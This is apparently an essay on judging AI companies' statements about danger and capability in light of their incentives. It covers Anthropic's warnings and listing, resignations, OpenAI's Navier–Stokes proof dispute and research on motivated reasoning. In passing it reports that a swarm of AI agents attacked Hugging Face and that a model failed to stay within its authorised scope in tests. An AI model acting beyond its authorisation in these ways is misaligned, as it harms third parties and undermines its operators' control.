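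Mafinyani also cites a Financial Times report, based on people with direct knowledge, that Anthropic held Mythos back because it lacked the computing power to offer it to everyone. This is more damaging than the share price because, if the report is right, Anthropic gave up very little by holding Mythos back, since it couldn't have served many more customers anyway. A security firm also tested eight open models on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight detected the main one. That weakens the claim that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, although recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than finding a new one.

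Sceptics often mention GPT-2, a model that OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 as too dangerous. The Straits Times recalls that the company later released it and nothing much happened. This is a good reason to doubt developers' judgement about danger, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was pretending to be worried.

Anthropic has also used danger in its advertising. NDTV Profit's *Doomsday Or Safety?* (2026) describes a 90-second film from July that promoted Claude with images of gravestones and burning homes and the question "Can AI be trusted?" Many viewers disliked it, and Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, said he had thought it was satire. The film may have done Anthropic more harm than good, but companies don't usually pay for advertising they expect to hurt them, so Anthropic presumably thought that talking about danger would help its brand.

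Most large technology companies have played down the risks of AI. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. In 2023 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said he had never worried about the technology. All three companies stood to gain a great deal from excitement about AI, so if frightening people reliably sold it, we would expect their leaders to try.

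Microsoft and Nvidia's silence doesn't settle the matter for Anthropic, because they make money from AI whichever developer is ahead, while Anthropic depends on its reputation for building powerful models carefully.

Altman's own record is some evidence against the marketing theory. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023, when he had a very successful product to sell, he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct. If talk of extinction helped sales, he should have been more inclined to use it in 2023 than in 2015. His earlier statement is also more informative, because he had less to gain when he made it.

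A company that tells governments its products are dangerous also risks that they will believe it and limit its sales. In *Security expert*, Crilly (2026) reported one specialist's view that Anthropic's warnings were "pure hype". According to a video accompanying the article, the United States had lifted export controls on two of the company's models, Mythos and Fable, after Anthropic added safeguards. This doesn't show that the warnings led to the controls.

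Some critics think Anthropic wants regulation because it would shut out competitors. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for rules that spare smaller companies not working on the most advanced models. Someone trying to keep start-ups out would be unlikely to ask for this exemption. But the rules would still apply to Anthropic's largest rivals, and complying might cost less for a company that already has a big safety team.

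A general warning from Anthropic seems to be weak evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The company has good reasons to issue such warnings even if they are exaggerated, though they may also lead to restrictions that hurt it. A specific admission about its own failures deserves more weight. Admissions about the whole industry fall somewhere in between. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies themselves were the next tier of risk, and called this "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). It was less awkward than it sounds, because any damage would also fall on his competitors. Quartz described the same essay as a "positioning statement".

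### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down. His two main reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

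Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes three steps that Anthropic's CEO proposed. First, Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish unfavourable findings. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits to the pace of progress, which would require an exemption from US competition law. Third, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments. Only the first step committed Anthropic to do something on its own, and Infobae points out that this step lets others check the company's work without slowing that work down.

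The essay contains the same mixture as Harris's confession. Amodei admitted that Anthropic had experienced incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, partly because it had failed to filter out all its faulty training environments. He also admitted that the company understood only a tiny part of what happens inside its models. These admissions could worry customers and investors, so they deserve extra weight. But he also described Anthropic's incidents as less serious than OpenAI's. That comparison favours his company, and readers shouldn't believe it more readily just because it appears next to an admission.

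Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to assess. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals at the time. A leader may gain if everyone slows down, because its rivals have less chance to catch up. A person can therefore be right about the danger and still propose a remedy that suits him. Karpf's main objection is that someone in Amodei's position, sincere or not, should not be deciding how the industry is regulated.

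Publishing the essay just before a share sale seemed to carry a cost. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported speculation that the banks handling the sale might lower their target price or postpone the sale. But Brad Gerstner, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, immediately said the sale would go ahead because "the market knows how to price risk". John Coffee, an expert on securities law, explained that disclosures approved by regulators limit a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes.

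The sale went ahead on 19 November, and the opening share price valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, about what the company had reportedly been seeking before the essay. If the essay lowered the price, the effect wasn't obvious. This doesn't prove that Amodei expected the essay to be harmless. The legal rule depends on what the speaker stood to lose when making the statement, which is sensible, because a risk that someone knowingly took is informative even if nothing went wrong. But the investors' confidence suggests that the risk was smaller than it looked.

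Altman's response to the essay illustrates how a sacrifice can be smaller than it appears. He said that OpenAI no longer planned to list its shares in 2026 because the safety situation made this an "ill-advised moment". Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, so it was giving up a listing that was unlikely to happen that year anyway.

In September, ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg, unlike Amodei, had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He also said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company trying to catch up has an obvious reason to oppose a slowdown, so his opinion should barely change anyone's mind. His remark about the delay is slightly more informative because it reveals a problem with Meta's own product, but it also helped his case by suggesting that companies could slow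 down by themselves when necessary.

Since the listing, the question has become whether Anthropic will act on Amodei's words. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports critics' view that public ownership will test its commitment to putting safety before commercial success. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, notes that the company wants investors' money without giving them much say, which should help it resist pressure for quick profits. But the journalist Jasmine Sun, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, expects the company to spend the money on computing power to reach self-improving AI before its rivals. Such spending would be consistent with the essay, in which Amodei never promised to slow down alone, but it would make the essay weaker evidence that he is willing to give anything up.

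Amodei's first promise has been partly tested. METR must have begun its 11-week investigation before the essay appeared, so Anthropic was already giving an outside evaluator some access when he promised more. He had also said that the company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic kept to this when it redacted METR's assessment, because they can't tell which kind of material was removed.

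### A shelved model and a resignation

Actions are generally more informative than essays, but only if the person or company gives up something they would rather have kept. It also matters who bears the loss, because a chief executive may be more willing to risk shareholders' money than his own. An action that is easy to undo is less convincing, since someone who is pretending can reverse it once people stop watching.

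| Statement or act | What it cost | Who bore the cost | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June warning | Some risk of regulation and lost sales, offset by attention | The company | Yes, the company can change its tone |
| Amodei's essay | Some risk of a lower share price, and closer outside scrutiny | Shareholders, including Amodei and his staff | Partly, because people would notice a broken promise |
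| Zuckerberg's reply | Almost nothing | Nobody | Yes |
| The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* | Possible harm to careers | The people who signed | No, but the harm may be small |
| OpenAI shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost or delayed sales | OpenAI and its investors | Yes, by releasing the model later |
| Jacob Coxon leaving Anthropic | His job and his unvested shares | Coxon | No |

The risk of signing an employees' letter depends on who else signs and what the employer thinks of it. The first person to sign a letter that their employer hates may be risking their job, but someone who signs after hundreds of colleagues, or after their chief executive has published an essay with nearly the same title, risks very little. Readers should therefore not count each name as a separate piece of evidence.

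OpenAI gave up more when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that cared only about short-term sales might have released it anyway, so the decision is some evidence that the problem was real. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Its agents had already attacked one company, another incident could have led to lawsuits or new rules, and customers don't want a model that does things they haven't authorised. The decision is therefore stronger evidence of a serious fault in the model than of OpenAI putting safety ahead of profit.

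Jacob Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic when he resigned in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The 27-year-old researcher had spent three years working on model training at the two companies, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees had to stay for six before their shares vested and became theirs. Other researchers had left AI companies over safety, but presumably after their shares had vested.

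The size of the sacrifice isn't public, but it was probably large. According to The Week, nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees were millionaires after the listing. Coxon also gained attention. His announcement had more than 115 million views within days, and fame can lead to jobs, donations or a book. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might benefit if Anthropic did badly. However, he criticised OpenAI just as harshly, which someone trying to protect those shares would have avoided. His resignation is hard to explain unless he believed most of what he said.

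Some of his claims are more credible than others. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he was worried about what it might do under pressure. The first statement weakened his own story. Because it is a critic's statement against interest, it deserves more weight than his general charge that neither company acts responsibly. His claim that senior people express more fear in private than in public is testimony about other people, and his resignation doesn't show that he understood them correctly.

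Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic gave that claim some support. Gândul's *Avertismentul unui cercetător Anthropic* reports that Evan Hubinger, who helps lead the company's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning AI far more capable than humans. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising such systems, said that more senior employees were generally more worried. Neither gave up his job, but telling the public that there is no plan is an unusual way to promote a company about to sell shares. At least some of the staff are therefore probably sincere in their fears. Anthropic could still have chosen to publicise those fears because they help its brand.

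### Sincere people can be wrong

The ratio of 10 for a resignation is too high for a case like Coxon's, partly because journalists report on whoever happens to resign. That ratio would apply to an employee whom the reader had picked out beforehand. If a company has 100 employees, each with an independent 2% chance of resigning over a danger that isn't real, there is an 87% chance that at least one will resign. If the danger is real and each has a 20% chance, at least one resignation is almost certain. The news that somebody resigned therefore has a ratio of only about 1.15.

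The number of people who resign is more informative, and very few of Anthropic's thousands of employees have resigned publicly. This is not strong evidence that the rest are unworried. Hubinger stayed despite thinking there is a serious chance of disaster, and others may believe they can do more good inside the company or be waiting for their shares to vest.

There is also a gap between what someone believes and what is true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person who believes in the danger resigns 20% of the time and one who doesn't resigns 2% of the time. A resignation then has a ratio of 10 for the claim that the person believes in the danger. Now suppose that well-informed staff believe in it 80% of the time if it is real and 40% of the time if it isn't, perhaps because companies like Anthropic attract people who already worry about AI. The resignation's ratio for the danger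 itself is:

(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.02) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.02) = 0.164/0.092 = 1.8

A reader who started at 20% should therefore end at 31%, not 71%. A greater sacrifice would add little, because even proof that the person was sincere could not raise the ratio above 0.8/0.4, or 2. Beyond that, readers can learn more only by examining the reasons for the belief.

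## Judging an argument apart from its author's motives

A reader who can check an argument's reasoning and premises can often ignore its author. But most arguments about AI contain something that readers have to take on trust.

### When motives are relevant

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but that stopped mattering once chemists had tested this one.

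In debates about AI, the fallacy is usually a circumstantial ad hominem, which rejects an argument because of its author's situation. Suppose a chip maker argues that AI companies will need more computing power because each generation of models has used more than the last. Someone might reply that the chip maker sells computing power. That is a good reason to check the figures, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since the chip maker would be selling computing power either way.

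The philosopher Douglas Walton argued in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998) that accusing an arguer of bias is not always a fallacy. He treated this charge separately from the "circumstantial" ad hominem, which accuses people of not practising what they preach. In his view, it is fair to raise bias when the occasion calls for someone to weigh both sides and there are signs that they haven't. Readers expect that balance from a developer's safety assessment, but not from a lawyer's closing speech. A fair charge of bias lowers the arguer's credibility and obliges them to offer more support. It becomes a fallacy when the critic treats it as a refutation.

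### How an argument can replace its author

Yudkowsky explained in his essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* why a reader can sometimes disregard the speaker. He described a causal chain:

truth of the claim → strength of the argument → expert's belief

True claims tend to have stronger arguments, and stronger arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's belief is therefore evidence for a claim, but only because it suggests that the argument is strong. Once the reader knows how strong the argument is, the expert's belief adds nothing. In the language of probability, the argument screens off the expert:

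P(claim | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim | argument)

Suppose 80% of true claims of some kind have a strong argument behind them, and 10% of false ones do. An expert accepts 90% of strong arguments and 20% of weak ones. The table shows how confident different readers should be that a claim is true if they start at 20%. The last two rows describe a hurried reader who can tell strong arguments from weak ones only 80% of the time.

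| What the reader has | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's endorsement alone | 2.8 | 41% |
| An argument the reader has fully checked and found strong | 8 | 67% |
| The same argument and the expert's endorsement | 8 | 67% |
| An argument that looks strong to a hurried reader | 2.6 | 40% |
| The same argument and the expert's endorsement | 5.4 | 57% |

If the expert is paid to endorse everything, the endorsement provides no evidence. The hurried reader's confidence then drops from 57% to 40%, while the careful reader's stays at 67%. A person's stake therefore matters only to readers who rely on that person.

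Screening off fails in three places. First, an argument may have premises that rest on the author's word, such as the result of an unpublished test. Second, it may contain steps that the reader can't check, so most people are in the hurried reader's position whenever an argument becomes technical. Third, the author chose this argument over others, and a sound argument can still leave out a stronger one on the other side, which is the problem of filtered evidence again. Yudkowsky conceded something similar when he wrote that readers can never wholly do without authority, because a good authority is more likely to know of any evidence against the claim.

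### Marking the premises

A reader can deal with these failures one premise at a time:

1. Write out the premises and the conclusion, including any premise the author left unstated.
2. Check that the conclusion follows.
3. Mark a premise "checkable" if someone can test it without the author's help, and "trusted" if it rests on the author's word.
4. Estimate how probable each premise is, and reduce the estimate for the author's stake only where the premise is trusted.
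5. Ask what the other side's best argument would be, since the author had no reason to include it.

An employee of an AI company might argue that "horizons double every four months, so month-long tasks are near", and say that the company's newest model has a horizon of 20 hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. A working month is about 160 hours, or three doublings away, so the argument predicts month-long tasks in 12 months. The argument has four premises, and each estimate in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

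| Premise | Mark | Estimate if the author had no stake | Estimate after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest model has a horizon of 20 hours | Trusted, because the company has not published the test | 90% | 60% |
| Horizons have doubled about every four months | Checkable from published results | 90% | 90% |
| They will keep doubling at that rate for a year | Checkable only later, but readers can judge the reasons now | 50% | 50% |
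| Models that succeed on test tasks also manage real work of the same length | Checkable by customers | 60% | 60% |

Multiplying the estimates gives a 24% chance that all four premises hold if the author has no stake, and 16% after the discount. Even complete confidence in the author would raise the figure only to 27%, because most of the doubt concerns the last two premises. Lowering confidence in the whole conclusion because the author owns shares would also discount premises that don't depend on the author's honesty.

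These percentages are lower limits, since the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. If the company has exaggerated and the true horizon is 10 hours, month-long tasks are 16 months away instead of 12. If the company's figure is right but horizons double every seven months, month-long tasks are 21 months away. The public trend therefore deserves more scrutiny than the company's private figure, even though the private figure looks more suspicious. A model with a one-month horizon would also still fail half of its month-long tasks.

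The same procedure applies to sceptics. A critic who replies that test tasks are tidier than real work is disputing the fourth premise. Even if he has a book to sell, his motive doesn't matter if the tasks are public, because readers can check the claim themselves.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement

In September 2026 an AI company made a claim that outsiders could check unusually well, during a dispute in which nearly everyone had a stake. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody had known whether a fluid that starts out smooth could "blow up", or reach infinite speed within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution.

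On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased model had proved that a blow-up can happen. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof around 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof.

Late the night before, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released a related result with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. He published it with a statement objecting to how OpenAI had come to work on the problem. Many people then argued about the proof and OpenAI's conduct as if they were one question, but they raise at least four.

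| Question | Main evidence | Can outsiders check it without trusting OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proof valid? | The Lean code and the written paper | Yes, though the paper takes far longer |
| Does it settle the problem as mathematicians understand it? | The official problem and experts' opinions | Yes, but the answer partly depends on judgement |
| Did the model work independently? | Prompts, records and training data | Mostly not |
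| Who deserves credit? | Earlier papers and private conversations | Only for the published ideas |

### What Lean verified

Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from what came before, so OpenAI's motives have no effect on whether its code passes. Collas pointed out in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), written a few weeks before the announcement, that anyone can check a proof without the producer's permission. Checking a benchmark score, by contrast, usually requires access that the company can withdraw. OpenAI's rivals would be glad to find an error in the code, and they can look for one without OpenAI's permission.

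Lean cannot check whether the statement at the top of the file is the problem that people care about. Collas describes mathematicians who discovered halfway through a project that a statement Lean had accepted was not the theorem they meant. Lean gives functions arbitrary values for inputs where they are normally undefined, and this had changed the statement's meaning. So he wants to know who wrote the formal statement, and whether they finalized it before the model started work. The official Navier–Stokes problem dates from 2000, so OpenAI couldn't tailor it to a proof, but somebody still has to compare it with the Lean version. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that people had recently found shortcomings of this general kind, such as non-standard assumptions, in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs.

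A successful Lean check also does not show that the written paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 with a proof that factorised the expression wrongly, and asked it to write the proof in Lean. ChatGPT returned code with the correct factors, and the code passed even though the supplied proof was wrong.

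They then found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in the Navier–Stokes work itself. One step of the paper controls the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the function it starts from. The closest theorem in the code requires m + 5, which makes it weaker, and its proof sums a different series. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on the fluid's pressure by a different argument.

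Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code can't be used to verify the paper's arguments, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Researchers may gain attention by finding fault with a famous result, and this team also used an OpenAI product to help find the mismatch. Neither matters much, because anyone who knows the notation can compare the two documents and count the derivatives.

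The theorem is very probably true, but people still need to read the 166-page paper. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but struggled to learn anything from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans".

### Which problem OpenAI solved

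The official problem has four versions, and proving any one counts as a solution. Versions A and B say that a fluid with no outside force acting on it stays smooth forever. OpenAI proved versions C and D, which say that a blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force is allowed.

Most experts write the problem without the force because they assumed it made no difference, but OpenAI's method depends on the force. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* therefore concluded that the problem as written had been solved, but that some mathematicians might see the solution as a loophole. Version A could still be true. A reader can confirm all this from the official text. Mathematicians are the ones to judge whether that text captures what they wanted to know, and OpenAI's opinion on this carries no special weight.

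On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* described this as stronger than OpenAI's result. If the proof is correct, it removes the objection about the loophole. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Nobody outside the team had checked the claim when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported on it. Until the certificate is public, readers have to take part of the proof on trust, and they should discount the claim for the pair's stake in beating OpenAI.

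The Clay Mathematics Institute has not ruled on either result. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), from 11 September, said that the problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, is no firmer. It refers to "claims" that the problem has been settled and explains that the prize rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the rules require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The absence of a prize in December 2026 is therefore almost no evidence against the proof.

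OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treated this as revealing, reasoning that a company that had unambiguously solved the problem would claim the money. But $1 million is trivial to a company that investors value at more than $1 trillion, and claiming it would have made the dispute with Buckmaster worse. The code is available, so there is little point in guessing at the company's motives.

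### How independently the model worked

"Independently" could mean without human direction or without using anyone else's unpublished work. By OpenAI's own account, staff gave the agents a lot of direction. They assigned the different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out friction, staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to pass useful ideas between groups, and switched to a better-trained version of the model during the effort.

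These details make the model look less autonomous than the headlines did, so OpenAI's stake gives it no reason to invent them. Journalists seem to have been unsure how to describe the result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in the headline and "Mathematicians at OpenAI" in the summary beneath it.

It is much harder to establish whether OpenAI benefited from Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work. The company says it began on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It also says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication and that nobody looked up specific user data. But the pair had used Codex throughout their project, and OpenAI "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's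 historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that other scientists need to know whether they can safely use such tools for unpublished discoveries.

Only OpenAI can inspect its prompts, logs and training data, so others have to take its denial on trust. The published proofs offer some indirect evidence. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, said the company's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's, but its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method.

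The similarity is weaker evidence of a leak than it seems, because the method was already in published papers, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and versions C and D are in the official problem. Suppose the agents would have arrived at this method 90% of the time if the pair's work had leaked into the model, and 60% of the time if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the similarity raises the probability of a leak from 20% to only 27%.

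The rumour may have helped OpenAI even if it contained no mathematics. Someone who hears that a problem has just been solved learns that it is solvable with current methods, which makes it much easier to justify using 10,000 agents on it. By its own account, OpenAI acted when it did partly because of the rumour.

### Credit and Buckmaster's own stake

Few seriously dispute that the main idea came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years developing a way to make fluid equations blow up by adding small, high-frequency corrections that the existing flow amplifies. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) described Alpöge and Buckmaster's result as an extension of this approach. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) noted that OpenAI's solution follows a closely related strategy by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose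 papers OpenAI cites. Specialists can compare the papers for themselves. OpenAI also accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force.

Outsiders can't check what the two sides said the weekend before the announcement. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper on the Navier–Stokes result and wanted to exclude Alpöge because he works for a competitor. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, someone asked why he would ruin his career. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement that would recognise the pair's priority.

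Buckmaster also had a stake, because he had spent about a year on this approach and OpenAI had apparently reached the more famous result first. Readers who believe his work influenced OpenAI will give him more of the credit. His collaborator's employer was OpenAI's closest rival and was about ten weeks from selling shares to the public. Buckmaster says the collaboration was personal and neither employer was involved, but this claim also rests on his word.

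Some of what he said went against his own interests. He credited the basic ideas to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, apologised for the quality of his own papers, and admitted that he had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not know whether it had used his data. "I am not accusing anyone of anything," he wrote, according to CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*. Someone who only wanted to damage OpenAI would have claimed more. His account of the calls deserves some weight, but it is still one participant's word against another's, and the theorem would be no less valid even if every detail of his account were true.

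Complete records would show who did what, but people would still disagree about how much credit to give for an idea and how much for completing the work. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian researcher, objects that OpenAI's paper names only "OpenAI" as its author, which makes it impossible to separate the contributions of the staff, the agents and the earlier mathematicians.

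### Did OpenAI overstate its result?

Three months before the announcement, a working group of 16 academics published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. They warned policymakers that technology companies have a "strong commercial incentive" to "overstate the capabilities of their products". They also objected to companies announcing results through press releases and using particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning. Mathematicians have their own stake, since AI threatens their funding and standing. But readers don't have to trust mathematicians to accept that the companies have this incentive, because it follows from how the companies make their money.

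An incentive to overstate doesn't prove that a company has done so, and OpenAI's central claim has held up well. It published the paper and the code together, and the theorem appears to be correct. Its claim to have resolved the Millennium problem is defensible because the announcement named versions C and D and mentioned the outside force, although many readers will have thought it had answered the wider question. However, OpenAI overstated the evidence when it described the Lean code as a formalisation of the results in its paper, since a reader would naturally think that Lean had checked the paper's reasoning.

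The charge fits best at the end of the announcement, where OpenAI moves from the theorem to AI in general and presents the results as further evidence of a "next period of AI progress". Lean can't check that inference. Collas had already asked how many attempts it took to produce an earlier set of OpenAI successes. This time, the company tried all the open Millennium problems and a few others, using about 300 billion tokens, roughly 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. It reported two successes and gave no results for the other problems. Readers therefore know that the model can sometimes solve an extremely hard problem, but not how often.

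A later announcement came closer to what the declaration had complained about. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics, but it withheld the proof. For two weeks, outsiders had little more than the company's word. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI said it was satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code matched the first half of the problem. The committee published about a million lines of code, but the 1,147-page written proof remained private and nobody had explained why. A sensible reader would have been very doubtful of the claim in October and much less so after the code came out.

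Anthropic's staff have the same incentive. On 20 November, the day after the company's shares began trading, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He said that the obvious cynical explanation of the timing was wrong, according to CzechCrunch. The next day, two independent groups declared "full confidence" in the 17 million lines of Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Techno-Science reports that the checkers also confirmed that the formal statement matched the original hypothesis and that the proof used no extra assumptions. Readers can therefore accept the theorem without deciding whether to believe Alpöge about the timing, though the timing might still be relevant to how Anthropic handles publicity.

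## Telling persuasion from incentive in your own change of mind

Someone who carefully discounts a developer's claims may also own its shares, hope to work there, or have spent years criticising it. When they change their mind about AI, they should ask, as they would of an executive, whether they would have come to believe the same thing even if it were false.

Persuasion is harder to tell from incentive in your own case, because people know their reasons for a belief better than its causes. A reason supports the belief, while a cause is whatever led the person to hold it. Suppose a researcher joins an AI company and a year later thinks its safety plans are sound. Her reason may be a good test result, but the causes may also include her shares in the company and a year of lunches with colleagues who trust the plans.

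### Why introspection doesn't help much

In motivated reasoning, the conclusion someone wants steers their thinking, often without their noticing. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people try to build a case that would convince an impartial observer, and reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. But their wishes affect which memories they search and how hard they look for flaws. In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little, while men showed no such difference.

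If the researcher examines her own thinking, she will find real reasons, each of which she may have weighed honestly, but not the objections she never looked for. Her evidence is filtered, like a company's press release, except that she did the filtering herself and kept no record of it.

### Experiments that assign people a side

Surveys can't easily show whether a stake changes beliefs, because people choose their jobs and investments partly based on what they already believe. Experimenters can avoid this by assigning people a side at random.

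In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave 94 people the same papers about a lawsuit over a road accident. Each person played either the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, or the defendant. They guessed what a judge had awarded, said what settlement they would consider fair, and then tried to negotiate one. Some learned their role before reading the papers and others after reading them but before negotiating, so only the first group read the evidence knowing which side they were on.

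The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses was about $25,500 larger when people knew their roles first, which is a large effect given that the judge's actual award was $30,560. Pairs who knew their roles first also settled less often. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attributed the bias to people evaluating information selectively, much as Kunda would have predicted.

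The original figures are probably too high. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. The effect on guesses about the judge fell from 0.93 standard deviations to 0.39. A Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured a model with no effect on settlement, although Hippel and Hoeppner considered their replication a success.

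In a related experiment, *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a remedy by giving the same case to 98 business students and asking half of them to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before negotiating. This reduced the average gap between the two sides' guesses from $21,783 to $4,676, and 96% of these pairs settled, compared with 65% of the others. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

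In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied people with much more practice at arguing. At four international debating competitions, 473 debaters had 15 minutes to prepare speeches for or against motions they had not chosen, such as one regretting free movement within the European Union. Just before speaking, they estimated how likely factual statements that would help one side were to be true, and could win money for accuracy. One statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in Europe's passport-free area.

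Before the debaters learned which side they would argue, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, each group thought facts that favored its side were more likely to be true, and the groups' estimates differed by 7.2 percentage points. Their predictions of which side would win in the other rooms, where their own speaking skill couldn't affect the result, also differed by 5.9 points. Their donations to charities related to the motion did not differ significantly at that stage.

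Hearing the other side for an hour didn't clearly reduce the bias. Debaters could name more opposing arguments afterwards, but the two sides' beliefs about the facts still differed by 5.1 points, and about 80% of that gap remained the next day. Experienced debaters showed roughly half as much bias about the facts, but no less bias about which side would win. The competitions' adjudicators predicted that debaters would favour their own side, so the bias persists even though people in the debating world know about it.

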